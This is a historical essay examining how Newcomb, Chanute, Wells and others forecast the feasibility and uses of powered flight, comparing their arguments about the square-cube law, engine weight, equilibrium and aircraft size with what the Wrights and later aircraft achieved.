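Newcomb's argument about strength was sounder. When every dimension of a machine is doubled, each strut carries eight times the load on four times the cross-section, so the stress in it doubles. Thinning the parts to save weight only makes them weaker. Lanchester's calculation starts from the same problem. Chanute, who surveyed flight for The Popular Science Monthly (1904) after the Wrights had succeeded, also expected aeroplanes to stay small.

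Newcomb looked to a new material to make flight possible. In 1901 he asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. The Wrights came close to that weight with wood, cloth and wire. Without its engine and pilot, the Flyer weighed about 0.8 pounds per square foot of wing, including the rudder, propellers and chains. Its two wings, one above the other and joined by struts and diagonal wires, formed a deep frame like a bridge truss. The shape of the frame made it stiff, so the Wrights needed no new metal.

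### Enlarging a Langley model

Langley's 1896 model and the Flyer make a fair test of the law, because both flew but only the Flyer carried a man. The model weighed between 25 and 30 pounds, spanned nearly 14 feet and had a steam engine of about one horsepower. The table uses 30 pounds and 14 feet. The middle column gives calculated figures for the model enlarged to the Flyer's span, with nothing else changed.

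| | Langley's model | The model enlarged | Wright Flyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | 14 feet | 40 feet | 40 feet |
| Total weight | 30 pounds | about 700 pounds | 750 pounds |
| Power | 1 horsepower | about 39 horsepower | 12 horsepower |
| Weight carried per horsepower | 30 pounds | about 18 pounds | 62.5 pounds |

With the Wrights' motor, which weighed 15 pounds per horsepower, the enlarged model would have needed an engine of nearly 600 pounds. That would have left a little over 100 pounds for the wings, propellers, fuel and pilot together, which is far too little. Newcomb's argument works well against this machine with this engine.

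By the end of 1903, people had solved the problem of engine weight in two ways. The Wrights designed wings and propellers so much better that a machine of about the same weight flew on less than a third of the power. On Langley's team, Charles Manly built a petrol motor that gave about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds with its cooling water, or about 4 pounds per horsepower. At that ratio, the enlarged model would need only about 160 pounds of engine and have more than 500 pounds to spare. Manly's motor was in the full-size machine that fell with him aboard, the failure that led Newcomb to write his 1903 essay.

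This shows that weight and power no longer ruled flight out. It doesn't prove that Langley's machine would have flown, since it still had to be strong enough and stay balanced.

### Bell's small cells

Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, found a different way around the law and described his method in National Geographic in 1903. He built large kites by joining many small tetrahedral cells (pyramids with four triangular faces) instead of enlarging a single cell. A thousand cells have a thousand times the weight and surface area of one. The load on each square foot therefore stays the same, so a large kite needs no more wind to lift it than a small one.

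Newcomb replied in the 1906 essay. He praised Bell's "cheery optimism" and fully conceded the point, writing "This is quite true". He had meant the law to apply only to two machines of different sizes "on the same model throughout". He then joked that enough humming-birds could carry a party of excursionists if anyone could combine their forces. He added that ten thousand watch-case machines might carry a man, but asked how anyone would harness them together.

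A kite made of many small cells needs a frame to hold them, and their edges and joints add drag. Bell's kite *Cygnet* had more than 3,000 cells. In December 1907, towed by a steamer, it lifted an army lieutenant, Thomas Selfridge, to 168 feet and kept him up for seven minutes. The small cells kept weight from growing faster than surface as the kite got bigger, but they made a poor aeroplane, and Bell's later versions with engines barely left the ground.

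Newcomb's concession damaged his case more than Bell's kites did. If the law covers only enlargements of a single model, it doesn't apply to a machine with a second wing, a better wing or a lighter engine. Yet a few pages later he declared that no possible combination of known materials and machinery would work. He had shown that one way of making a large flying machine is bad, but nothing in the essay shows that every other way fails.

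### Landing and engine failure

Newcomb's other objections were about danger. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the best known, from the 1903 article. Since an aeroplane stays up only because it moves, Newcomb asked how the pilot was "ever going to stop". If he slowed down he would begin to fall, and once he stopped he would drop "a dead mass". Newcomb did not think any inventor had even sketched a convincing answer.

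Newcomb was picturing a landing at several hundred feet per second (300 feet per second is about 205 miles per hour). His example was a flat plane ten feet square carrying a man, a load of about 1.5 pounds per square foot. The Wright Flyer carried almost exactly that load at 31 miles per hour, or 45 feet per second. Newcomb was thinking of flat surfaces at a very slight tilt, but Lilienthal had found that curved wings at small angles give several times as much support than flat ones.

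Newcomb also came close to describing how a pilot lands. He wrote that the pilot might tilt the wing more steeply, but that this would increase the resistance. Pilots use that resistance to slow the machine near the ground, while the steeper tilt lets the wing hold it up at a lower speed. The Flyer landed into a strong wind and touched the sand at about a jogging pace.

By 1903 glider pilots had solved the problem of stopping, having landed thousands of times without an engine. In an account of their work reprinted by the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, the Wrights divided their predecessors into two schools. Langley and the inventor Hiram Maxim gave most of their attention to powered flight, while Lilienthal and others concentrated on gliding. Newcomb discussed Langley and Maxim but never mentioned a glider. He took it as a bad sign that Maxim had not followed up the experiment in which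 his huge steam machine lifted itself off its rails.

The same gap weakened his argument about engine failure. A steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes, but a flying machine, Newcomb wrote in 1901, "would fall to the ground like a wounded bird". He argued that nobody would travel by steamer if ships sank whenever their engines stopped. But an aeroplane with enough height and working controls can glide down. The danger was still real, and Newcomb had warned that propellers might break. In September 1908 a propeller broke on a machine that Orville Wright was flying near Washington, and the crash killed his passenger, the same Lieutenant Selfridge who had gone up in Bell's kite. Newcomb's mistake here was to underestimate how much danger people would accept, since the deaths of early pilots did not stop others from flying.

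One of Newcomb's minor points came nearer to the real difficulty. He noted that a bird has its brain and nerves built in, while a machine has to carry a man to guide it, and he counted the man as 150 pounds of dead weight. The Wrights also thought the pilot was central to the problem, but because of equilibrium, which was their greatest worry and which Newcomb hardly touched on. They gave the pilot controls and spent years learning to use them.

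### Airships, shoes and the cost of a ticket

The square-cube law favours anything that floats. Doubling a balloon's dimensions gives it eight times the lifting power but, at the same speed, only four times the resistance. Newcomb therefore expected that any air travel possible with existing knowledge would be by airship. He described one at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long, faster than any Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg*, which carried paying passengers across the Atlantic in 1936, was 804 feet long and 135 feet across. The same reasoning that misled him about aeroplanes gave a good forecast for airships, because simply enlarging an airship does improve it.

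Newcomb doubted that either machine would pay. Much of the cost of moving goods from Chicago to London lay in loading and unloading them, and he believed that delivering a pair of shoes from a New York shop to the customer's house cost more than shipping it across the ocean. A faster crossing would do little to reduce these handling and delivery costs. His economic reasoning was sound, and ships still carry most of the world's freight. He was less careful about passengers. In 1901 he found it "hardly conceivable" that a Bostonian would reach New York faster by air than by rail, and he expected that even with some new metal or force a flying machine would carry only its owner. Both forecasts concern how aircraft would be used, and they would have been wrong even if his doubts about feasibility had been justified.

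### Old problems and new agencies

Newcomb's last argument rested on the history of invention rather than on aerodynamics. He wrote that, as "an almost universal rule", people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only by discovering some agency those predecessors had no conception of. His example was wireless telegraphy. Everyone had heard of Guglielmo Marconi, who made it work, but Marconi depended on James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who had discovered the waves. Flight was one of the oldest unsolved problems, so Newcomb argued that it needed "a great discovery, not a great invention".

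In 1901 Newcomb had supported the rule with several cases. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to square the circle, double the cube and trisect the angle, then proved that nobody could. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to bring down rain with dynamite, which Newcomb thought as absurd as trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor with it. He also argued that a wise man asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would have predicted flying machines, but not the steamship, railway, telegraph or telephone.

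This argument has some merit. A problem that has beaten many capable people is probably harder than one nobody has tried, and past wonders are no reason to expect a particular new one soon. But the examples are weaker than they look. Mathematicians had proved that the circle cannot be squared, but nobody had proved that flight was impossible, and birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible in some form. The example of 1800 is historically wrong. In 1791 the English physician Erasmus Darwin had published a few lines of verse predicting steam-driven barges, carriages and flying chariots, and the first two had come true by the time Newcomb wrote.

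The rule also gives no way to determine whether the new agency has already arrived. Newcomb asked whether steel, cloth and wire could fly when moved "by the power of electricity or steam", and did not mention petrol. If the light petrol engine counts as a new agency, the rule may be correct, but its condition had been met by 1903, so it was no reason to doubt that a man-carrying aeroplane could be built. If the engine was only an improvement on known machinery, the Wrights' flight disproved the rule.

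In August 1911 Harry Atwood flew more than 1,200 miles from St. Louis to New York, in stages, in a Wright biplane of wood, wire and cloth with a petrol engine. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* began with Newcomb's sentence about known substances and known forces, and accused him of branding the aeroplane "a mechanical absurdity". The phrase was harsher than anything in his essays, but the flight met every condition he had set. Newcomb had died in July 1909. In his last article on the subject, which The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) discussed, he was still unconvinced that the progress of flight was of much practical value.

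## How did those who expected flight reach their view, and how right were they?

Octave Chanute concluded in 1894 that people would probably fly. His book *Progress in Flying Machines* was a long review of earlier attempts, most of them failures. He had studied much the same facts as Newcomb, including the square-cube law, but by 1906 Newcomb was sure that no combination of known materials and machinery could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb treated flight as a single problem that needed one great discovery, while Chanute divided it into ten smaller problems and asked how far experimenters had got with each.

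### Ten problems instead of one

Chanute noticed that the failures had many causes. He reasoned that a successful machine would have to meet many separate conditions. He thought engineers could probably meet each one in more than one way, and that a designer would then have to fit the solutions together.

| Problem | Chanute's judgement in 1894 |
|---|---|
| 1. Resistance and supporting power of the air | Approximately known |
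| 2. The motor | Light enough to make a start |
| 3. The means of propulsion | Solved, by either screws or beating wings |
| 4. The form of the machine | Fixed wings look best |
| 5. The area of wing | Approximately known |
| 6. Materials | Uncertain, but not pressing until something flies |
| 7. Equilibrium | Open, and the most important |
| 8. Steering | Open, but looks solvable |
| 9. Starting under all conditions | Open |
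| 10. Landing safely anywhere | Open, and with starting probably the last to be solved |

Chanute was too optimistic about how well aerodynamics and propellers were understood. He thought a designer could calculate lift and resistance without large errors. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers recall that they began with the same faith in the published data and discarded all of it after two years. They then measured nearly 50 wing shapes. They had also hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that none existed, even though ships had used propellers for a century. It took them several months of argument to work out their own. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

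Chanute set too high a standard for starting and landing. He wanted a machine that could rise from any spot, and he expected designers to achieve this eventually with a surface that could spin as a lifting screw and then lock in place as a wing. Builders found it easier to prepare the ground. The Wrights took off in 1903 from a 60-foot rail, facing a strong wind, and most aeroplanes still need a runway.

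Chanute described how a bird lands and suggested that a machine could copy it, nine years before Newcomb asked how a pilot would ever stop and judged that no inventor had answered convincingly. In Chanute's method, the pilot would tilt the wings back to about 36 degrees, let the air pressure slow the machine, and then level out to touch down. He expected flying speeds of 20 to 40 miles per hour, and the Flyer's airspeed of 31 was near the middle of that range.

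### How heavy could the engine be?

Engineers had long considered the motor the hardest part of the problem, and Chanute thought they had been right. He estimated that a bird's flight muscles produce one horsepower for every 20 pounds in ordinary flight, and one for every 5 or 6 pounds in the brief effort of taking off. When he surveyed engines in 1890, the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, gas engines 88 and electric motors 130.

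To find out how light an engine had to be, he made a calculation in three steps:

1. He estimated how much weight one horsepower could keep in the air. Langley had reported 209 pounds and Maxim 133, but both had tested bare planes, without the drag of a body and frame. Five results from complete flying models ranged from 72 to 110 pounds, and Chanute settled on 100 for an aeroplane.
2. He estimated how much of that weight could go to the motor and its fuel. Fixed wings bear only a steady pressure, so he thought the structure and one man would take up half the weight and leave half for the motor. Beating wings reverse the strain at every stroke and must be stronger, which would leave only a quarter.
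3. He multiplied the two figures to get the heaviest motor that each kind of machine could carry.

| Kind of machine | Weight carried per horsepower | Share available for the motor | Heaviest possible motor per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws | 45 pounds | one third | 15 pounds |
| Beating wings | 100 pounds | one quarter | 25 pounds |
| Aeroplane | 100 pounds | one half | 50 pounds |

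On these figures, an aeroplane could fly with a motor weighing 50 pounds per horsepower, not much lighter than the steam engines of 1890. Yet Chanute concluded only that success looked possible with motors weighing 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower. He pointed out that a machine needs more power to climb than to fly level, and that nobody had tested his estimate of the motor's share.

He was right to leave a margin, because a ceiling of 50 pounds of motor per horsepower was far too high. The five model results average 85 pounds of total weight per horsepower, and only one reached 100. In a paper he read thirteen days after the Wrights' first powered flights, Chanute (1904) left out some doubtful results and put the figure for models at 30 to 55 pounds. If the motor makes up half of that, it can weigh 15 to 28 pounds per horsepower. At 50 pounds per horsepower, the Flyer's 12-horsepower engine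 would have weighed 600 of the machine's 750 pounds, leaving 150 for the wings, the propellers and the pilot.

The lower figure was fairly accurate, since the Flyer's engine weighed 15 pounds per horsepower. The Wright brothers would have accepted more weight per horsepower. Their first plan was for a machine of about 600 pounds with an 8-horsepower motor weighing up to 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower.

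Builders had already met Chanute's requirement when he published it. Lawrence Hargrave, who built flying models in Australia, had made a steam engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, including a little fuel and water. Maxim had made a much larger one that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower, including the condenser. The lowest weight per horsepower had fallen from 60 pounds to 8 in about four years. Chanute also mentioned that a gas or petroleum engine might eventually suit flying machines better than steam, and he was right.

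Nobody could simply order an engine light enough for flight. When the Wrights wrote to manufacturers in the winter of 1902, most replied that they were too busy. One offered a 135-pound motor rated at 8 horsepower, but the brothers suspected that the rating was inflated. They designed their own and had it running on a test block within six weeks. By then a good machine shop could build a light enough engine even with little experience of petrol engines. The brothers' only earlier one had been the engine that drove their workshop.

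Chanute accepted the square-cube law and admitted that he did not know how much it would limit the size of flying machines. Newcomb started from a tiny machine and showed that enlarging it makes flight harder. Chanute started from the smallest machine that could carry one man, the easiest useful case under the law, and asked whether existing engines were light enough for it. Unlike Newcomb's conclusion, Chanute's advice that experimenters build no larger than necessary follows from the law.

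### Learning to balance before adding a motor

The motor was nearly good enough, and Chanute called equilibrium "the most important and difficult" of the remaining problems. Almost every practical trial he had reviewed had failed for lack of it. He advised experimenters to build a full-size machine without a motor and have a man aboard learn to balance it in the wind. For safety, he suggested launching from the deck of a moving steamer over a warm sea, with the operator in a cork jacket. Chanute expected that once someone had solved equilibrium, the other problems, except starting and landing, would be fairly quick and easy to solve.

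The Wrights followed nearly that order, but they had read Chanute's book. When Wilbur asked the Smithsonian in 1899 what to read about flight, it recommended three works, including *Progress in Flying Machines*, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. Chanute's forecast helped bring about the Wrights' success, so that success is not an independent check on it. But the Smithsonian also recommended Langley's book, and the brothers read both. They preferred gliding partly because they disliked the "wasteful extravagance" of putting costly machinery on wings that nobody could manage.

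The Wrights disagreed with Chanute about how to balance a flying machine. He wanted one that would right itself if possible. One common method was to set the wings in a shallow V, so that the side that dipped got more lift and rose again. The Wrights objected that this made a machine rock and worked only in calm air. They also rejected Lilienthal's method of swinging the body, because gusts push harder on a larger wing while the pilot's weight stays the same. They built a machine with no tendency to right itself and gave the pilot a way to twist the wings, so that the wind supplied the correcting force.

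The Wrights found it hard to get practice. In 1900 they planned to fly their glider on a rope in a steady wind for hours at a time, but it produced so little lift that they got only about two minutes of gliding in the whole season. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly a thousand glides, which Wilbur estimated gave them about four hours of practice.

Those glides revealed a fault that nobody had predicted. Occasionally one wing rose and would not come down, and the glider slid sideways and spun. Smithsonian Magazine's *To Fly!* describes how Orville worked out on the night of 2 October that the fixed tail was pushing the machine into the spin. The brothers made the tail movable and linked it to the wing-twisting control. Together with the elevator in front, this let the pilot tip the machine up and down, roll it and turn it. The aeronautical engineer Culick considers this three-axis control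 their greatest technical achievement. The episode is good evidence for Chanute's advice, because the brothers could hardly have found the fault on paper, and finding it with a motor aboard would have been far more dangerous.

Gliding also gave the Wrights a better estimate of power than Chanute's, which was 100 pounds per horsepower and came from small models. In his September 1901 lecture, only weeks after telling Orville that flight was a lifetime away, Wilbur said that balancing and steering were the one serious difficulty left. From the angle at which their full-size glider descended with a man on it, he calculated that it met 40 pounds of resistance at 24 miles per hour, which takes about 2⅓ horsepower to overcome. Allowing for the weight of a motor, he thought that a 6-horsepower motor weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough. The glider and pilot weighed 240 pounds, so the whole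 machine would have carried about 57 pounds per horsepower, compared with 62.5 for the Flyer.

Chanute was right that a practical aeroplane had to wait until someone solved equilibrium, but a short, straight hop needed less control than he supposed. The Wrights flew under power before they had fully solved it. In 1904 their machine sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and in 1905 it hit a thorn tree on one flight. They did not fully cure the trouble until the end of September 1905, after which their flights quickly grew longer.

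### Was power or control the obstacle?

The Wrights' two schools, powered flight and gliding, disagreed about why nobody had flown. If the obstacle was power, the builder with the most powerful engine for its weight should have succeeded first, and if it was control, the builder who had learned to handle a machine in the air should have. Four attempts to fly a full-size machine under power offer a rough test of these beliefs. Clément Ader, the third builder in the table, was a French electrical inventor.

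| | Maxim, 1894 | Langley, 1903 | Ader, 1897 | The Wrights, 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Steam, 363 horsepower | Petrol, 52 horsepower | Steam, 40 horsepower | Petrol, 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 8 pounds | About 4 pounds | About 7 pounds | 15 pounds |
| Weight of machine per horsepower | 22 pounds | Never flew | 27 pounds | 62.5 pounds |
| Cost | About $100,000 | $50,000 from the War Department, and Smithsonian funds | About $100,000 | Not recorded in full; paid from a bicycle business |
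| Outcome | Broke its guard rail and crashed | Fell into the river twice | Army refused more money | Four flights, the longest 59 seconds |

The builders with the three lightest engines failed, while the Wrights, whose engine was the heaviest for its power, succeeded. They also had limited funds. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, found no record of the engine's cost, but reports that their bicycle business brought in at most about $3,000 a year on average, which also had to cover their living expenses.

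Maxim's machine provides the best evidence that power was no longer the obstacle. Monash University's *Sir Hiram Maxim* describes how the wealthy inventor first measured wings and propellers on a 32-foot rotating arm at up to 60 miles per hour. He planned a machine of 5,000 pounds, but many parts proved too weak, and the stronger replacements added about 2,000 pounds. The machine ran along a railway track, with a second track above to stop it from rising far. By Chanute's account, the air carried the full 8,000 pounds at 36 miles per hour. On the last test, the lift was so strong that a wheel tore up about 100 feet of the upper track. Maxim's crew shut off the steam, and the machine dropped and broke. It had more than enough power to leave the ground, but the rails had been steering it, and it proved unstable in its moment of free flight.

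Ader's machine looked like a huge bird, weighed 1,100 pounds and had only 270 square feet of wing. The French War Department paid for it, and the officers who supervised the test found its balance so poor that they stopped the funding.

The comparison doesn't prove that control alone made the difference, because the Wrights were ahead in other ways. Their machine carried more than twice as much weight per horsepower as Maxim's or Ader's, thanks to better wings and propellers and a pilot who lay flat to reduce drag. At the Wrights' engine weight per horsepower, Maxim's engines would have made up about 5,400 of his machine's 8,000 pounds. The Wrights could manage with an ordinary engine because the rest of their machine was efficient. Their way of working may also have mattered. Smithsonian Magazine credits their habit of breaking a job into parts and practising each one, and Culick attributes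 part of their success to style. Four cases are too few to separate these causes.

Gliding alone was not enough either. Lilienthal died in a gliding accident, as did his English follower Percy Pilcher in 1899. Chanute, whose gliders made several thousand flights without an accident, never built a powered aeroplane.

Both beliefs were right at different times. In 1890, when engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, even a perfect pilot could not have kept a machine with the Flyer's wings in the air. By 1894 a few builders had light enough engines, and more power could not make up for a pilot who didn't know how to fly. Chanute recognised this change as it happened, but Langley and Manly spent most of the four years before their 1903 trials on the engine.

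### Why Langley's machine fell

When Langley published his figure of about 200 pounds per horsepower in 1891, he was careful not to say that flight was certainly possible. He recalled in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) that flight also depended on being able to leave the ground, fly level and come down safely, skills that nobody had yet explored. He had identified the missing part of the problem twelve years before his machine fell into the Potomac.

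It is less clear whether Langley's machine fell for lack of that art. Chanute offered three explanations in a single article. He first wrote that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed "simply because" their machines were not stable enough. A page later he blamed Langley's failures on the launching gear and added that these failures did not prove the machine worthless. He also thought the machine looked like an enlarged copy of the 1896 models and so must be very frail.

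Manly blamed "accidents in launching". He was aboard both times and knew the machine better than anyone, but he had also built its engine and had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that didn't fault the design. The Smithsonian, which published the memoir, supported him by pointing out that a French pilot had flown nearly 500 feet in August 1907 in a machine of essentially the same design. That flight shows that Langley's layout, with one pair of wings behind the other, could work, but not that his own frame was strong enough.

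*Note 28*, from a history of racing engines, blames structural weakness rather than the engine, though it wrongly states that nobody was aboard. The historian James Tobin, whose book is excerpted in Smithsonian Magazine, argues that Langley "got it wrong" by concentrating on the engine, and the magazine adds that the frame had no means of steering. That goes too far, since the memoir has a chapter on equilibrium and control, with drawings of the control mechanism and automatic balancing devices. Langley had worked on stability but had given his pilot no practice in the air.

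A weak structure and a faulty launch could easily have combined, because a frail frame is most likely to fail under the jolt of a catapult. Whatever the cause, the machine was never in the air long enough for anyone to learn whether Manly could have controlled it. Langley's failure shows that an excellent engine was not enough, but it is weak evidence about control. The evidence that control was the missing part comes mainly from Maxim, Ader and the Wrights' experience between 1902 and 1905.

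### Wells and the year 1950

Chanute was right that flight was feasible, but he avoided giving a date. He wrote only that success would come "perhaps at no very distant day", which was too vague to be proved wrong. The novelist H. G. Wells was more definite in his book of forecasts, *Anticipations of the Reaction of Mechanical and Scientific Progress upon Human Life* (1901). In the chapter on war, he suggested that most people who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Pilcher, Maxim and Chanute would expect a successful aeroplane to have flown and come home safely "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950".

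In a note to the transport chapter of *Anticipations*, Wells wrote that he had no disbelief in the "final practicability" of flying, but he doubted that it would ever do much to change transport. *The Future of the Air* (Slowik, 2023), a study of aviation in Wells's writing, counts *Anticipations* among his pessimistic works and describes him as doubting at first whether aircraft would exist at all. The text of *Anticipations* does not support the second point.

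Wells was literally correct that a successful aeroplane would "very probably" fly by 1950, but he was much too cautious about the date. The Wrights flew two years after he made this forecast, and by 1905 they were flying circuits and landing where they had started. He would hardly have chosen 1950 if he had thought success likely within five years. He also set his imagined air battle around 1950 and had it fought mainly with winged craft held up partly by gas bags. He was right that a steerable balloon would come first. In 1901 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris by taking an airship 3½ miles out and back in half an hour.

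In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells, who was hopeful about flight, predicted that it would probably come by 1950. That same year Wilbur Wright, discouraged by his experiments, told his brother that it would not come before 1951. Wells's latest likely date was therefore only a year before Wright's earliest.

About 80 per cent of the predictions in Wells's book proved at least partly right, according to a later count reported by The Wilson Quarterly. But his only evidence about aeroplanes was a list of people working on them. That was a fair reason to think flight possible, since several capable experimenters had achieved partial results, but he could not work out a date from it without a rate of progress, which engine weights would have given him. Elsewhere in the book he predicted that engines burning petroleum or some other explosive fuel would replace steam, but he never asked what a lighter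 engine would mean for flying.

Even the engine figures would not have been enough to predict when people would fly. In September 1901 Wilbur knew that several builders had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, and he had probably known it in August, when he made his gloomy forecast. But he could not know how long the problem of equilibrium would take to solve, because nobody had ever solved one like it. A forecaster could extrapolate from past engine weights, but control depended on two or three ideas the brothers had between 1899 and 1902.

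## Once aeroplanes flew, how well did people forecast their uses?

By September 1908 Wilbur Wright was flying before crowds in France, and few informed people still doubted that a machine could carry a person through the air. Forecasters still made large errors, but now about how much an aeroplane would carry, how far, at what price and for whom. According to Aviation Quotations, an online collection, Wilbur told an Illinois newspaper in March 1909 that the eventual use of the airship was "probably what we can least predict".

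Simon Newcomb had still ruled out long-distance flight in 1906. But in the September 1908 issue of *The Nineteenth Century*, a British magazine, he too accepted that flight was feasible and asked instead whether it would be useful.

### An airship half a mile long

The Dominion reported in a long summary that Newcomb judged aircraft by whether they could compete with the steamship, the railway or the mail coach. He thought the aeroplane failed this test at once, because carrying more required more wing, and the wing would soon become too large to manage. He also objected that an aeroplane could not stop in the air for repairs.

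An airship could float while its crew mended the engine, but it had to push an enormous bulk through the air to lift a small cargo. Newcomb calculated that a mail airship would burn several times as much coal as the engine of the Flying Scotsman express to carry the same load. The main remedy was to build larger airships, because lift grows faster than resistance and a larger ship burns less fuel per ton at a given speed. Ocean freight was already so cheap that Newcomb thought an airship would have to be at least half a mile long and 600 feet in diameter to compete.

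Newcomb was right about airships, which never took a significant share of ocean freight. The *Hindenburg*, one of the largest ever built, had roughly one sixty-fifth of the volume of his half-mile airship, and it burned in May 1937. He was also right that aeroplanes would not take bulk cargo from ships.

Newcomb went wrong by applying a test for freight to everything. Fuel per ton largely determines how wheat is transported, but a passenger weighs little and may pay a great deal to save several days. Newcomb had expected the useful exceptions to be "few and unimportant", but by the end of the 1950s more people were crossing the Atlantic by air than by sea. He had allowed that control over gravity, or an alloy ten times as rigid and strong as steel, might overturn his forecast, but the airliners that proved him wrong needed neither.

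### Chanute and the size of aeroplanes

Octave Chanute had been right that people would fly, but his forecasts of how they would use flying machines were nearly as modest as Newcomb's. In 1894 he expected the machines to carry three to ten passengers, rarely more, and never to compete for heavy freight. He pointed out that Maxim hoped to lift seven tons, half of it the machine's own weight, with 300 horsepower, while the same power could move 350 to 700 tons by rail or water, though more slowly. In the paper he read in December 1903, Chanute wrote that flying machines were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He expected people to use them for scouting, sport, carrying messages, reaching cliffs and other inaccessible places, and perhaps taking lifelines to wrecked ships.

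His speeds can be checked against records of early flights. *The Story of the Aeroplane*, an early history, lists a 1905 flight of 24.2 miles in 38 minutes and 13 seconds, an average of 38 miles per hour. In a 1920 article excerpted in Sunday Magazine's *A World Ruled From the Air*, Cuthbert Hicks of the British Air Ministry recalled that the record in 1910 was barely 50 miles per hour and gave the current one as 187.

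| Chanute's forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 mph soon after powered flight | 38 mph in 1905, about 50 by 1910 | Right |
| Perhaps 100 to 150 mph eventually | 187 mph by 1920 | Too low |
| Seldom more than three to ten passengers | A Russian aeroplane lifted 16 people in 1914; 21-seat airliners entered service in 1936 | Roughly right until the 1930s, then far too low |
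| No economic competition with ships or railways | Aircraft carry little of the world's freight by weight, but took over long-distance passenger travel | Right for freight, wrong for passengers |
| Military use first, with most value in scouting | Italian pilots scouted in Libya in 1911 | Right |
| Fewer wars | World wars began in 1914 and 1939 | Wrong |

He also described a motorless machine for sport, weighing 40 or 50 pounds, much like the hang gliders that became popular in the 1970s.

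Chanute's worst forecast was about the size of aeroplanes. In 1903 he applied the square-cube law to machines of "the same design" and concluded that they had to stay small. He foresaw the solution, that each square foot of wing would support more weight once higher speeds became safe, but he did not think this would be enough to carry much greater loads.

The Douglas DC-3, an American airliner of 1936, shows what he missed.

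| | Wright Flyer, 1903 | Douglas DC-3, 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 750 pounds | About 25,000 pounds |
| Weight on each square foot of wing | 1.5 pounds | About 25 pounds |
| Weight carried per horsepower | 62.5 pounds | About 12 pounds |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 15 pounds | A little over 1 pound |
| Engine's share of total weight | 24 per cent | About 10 per cent |

Chanute had assumed that each horsepower would carry about 100 pounds. The DC-3 airliner carried only an eighth of that, so he was far too optimistic about power, and this error alone would have led him to overestimate how large aeroplanes could become. The DC-3 could use so much power because its engines were so light. Chanute had used the rapid fall in engine weight to argue that people would fly, but he didn't extend that trend when he forecast the size of aeroplanes.

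A sceptic and an enthusiast had therefore misapplied the same law, the sceptic to whether an aeroplane could carry a man and the enthusiast to how many it could carry. Both worked out what happens when a builder enlarges one design, then applied the answer to designs that nobody had drawn yet. Other writers had even less excuse for the same mistake. In a 1910 manual quoted in Aviation Quotations, W. J. Jackman and Thomas Russell wrote that anyone expecting a twelve-seat aeroplane did not understand the theory. In June 1913, eight months before Igor Sikorsky took up the sixteen people in Russia, Waldemar Kaempffert, the managing editor of Scientific American, thought it unlikely that an aeroplane would ever carry more than five or seven passengers.

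### Thousand-foot aircraft

Ignoring the square-cube law led to the opposite error. In December 1911, the American magazine *Technical World* suggested that in 1950 there might be air-ships a thousand feet long, which it called "Mauretanias of the air" after the great Atlantic liner. Ptak reprints the passage in *A Vision of the Future*. The magazine relied on the pilot Charles Hamilton, who believed that builders could enlarge the existing form of aeroplane indefinitely, that speed and carrying power would grow in proportion, and that only cost had kept aeroplanes small.

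Hamilton was wrong about the existing form. The Flyer was 21 feet long. If it were enlarged to a thousand feet with nothing else changed, it would weigh about 36,000 tons, nearly as much as the *Mauretania*, and its struts would bear 48 times the stress. The largest aeroplane to fly by 1950, Howard Hughes's wooden flying boat, was 219 feet long and flew once, for about a mile.

The magazine predicted travel time much better than it predicted aircraft design. It expected fast aircraft to make London as quick to reach from New York as Chicago was in 1911. The best trains then took about 18 hours between New York and Chicago, and by 1950 airliners were flying from New York to London in less.

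William Dinwiddie, writing in *The Century Magazine* in June 1918, made a better forecast of size by calculating the power needed to carry a given load at a given speed. He estimated that a million-pound aeroplane flying from New York to London at 100 miles per hour would need about 40,000 horsepower. That would have taken a hundred of the best engines then available, but he expected engines ten times as powerful to arrive soon. The University of Houston's *A Crystal Ball* compares his machine with a modern Airbus, which also weighs more than a million pounds but uses ten times the power, flies five or six times as fast and has three times the range. Dinwiddie got the weight about right but was too cautious about power, speed and range, largely because he could not foresee the jet engine.

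Major Oliver Stewart, a British writer on aviation, predicted in 1927 that the first real airliner would be a flying boat carrying five or six hundred passengers. Ghosts of DC (2019), a local history site, notes that the Boeing 747 and Airbus A380 can carry more than 500. Both, however, are landplanes that need long paved runways.

### Who would fly the Atlantic?

In one of the best-known forecasts about passenger flight, the Harvard astronomer William H. Pickering wrote that the popular picture of giant machines taking "innumerable passengers" across the Atlantic must be "wholly visionary". He added that even if a machine got across with one or two people, only a capitalist who could own a yacht could afford it.

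Aviation Quotations traces the passage to Pickering's article *The Future of Artificial Flight*, published in the magazine *Aeronautics* in June 1908. This is a far better reference than most famous predictions have, but it is still second-hand. The compiler reports having copies of Newcomb's 1903 essay and the *New York Times* editorial, but doesn't mention having one of Pickering's article. By June 1908 the Wrights had already flown 24 miles, and Pickering was forecasting the cost and scale of flight, not denying that it was possible.

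Pickering began with the story of a scientist who had declared that no steamship could carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic. He said the story was probably false but useful as a warning against such forecasts, and then made a similar argument himself.

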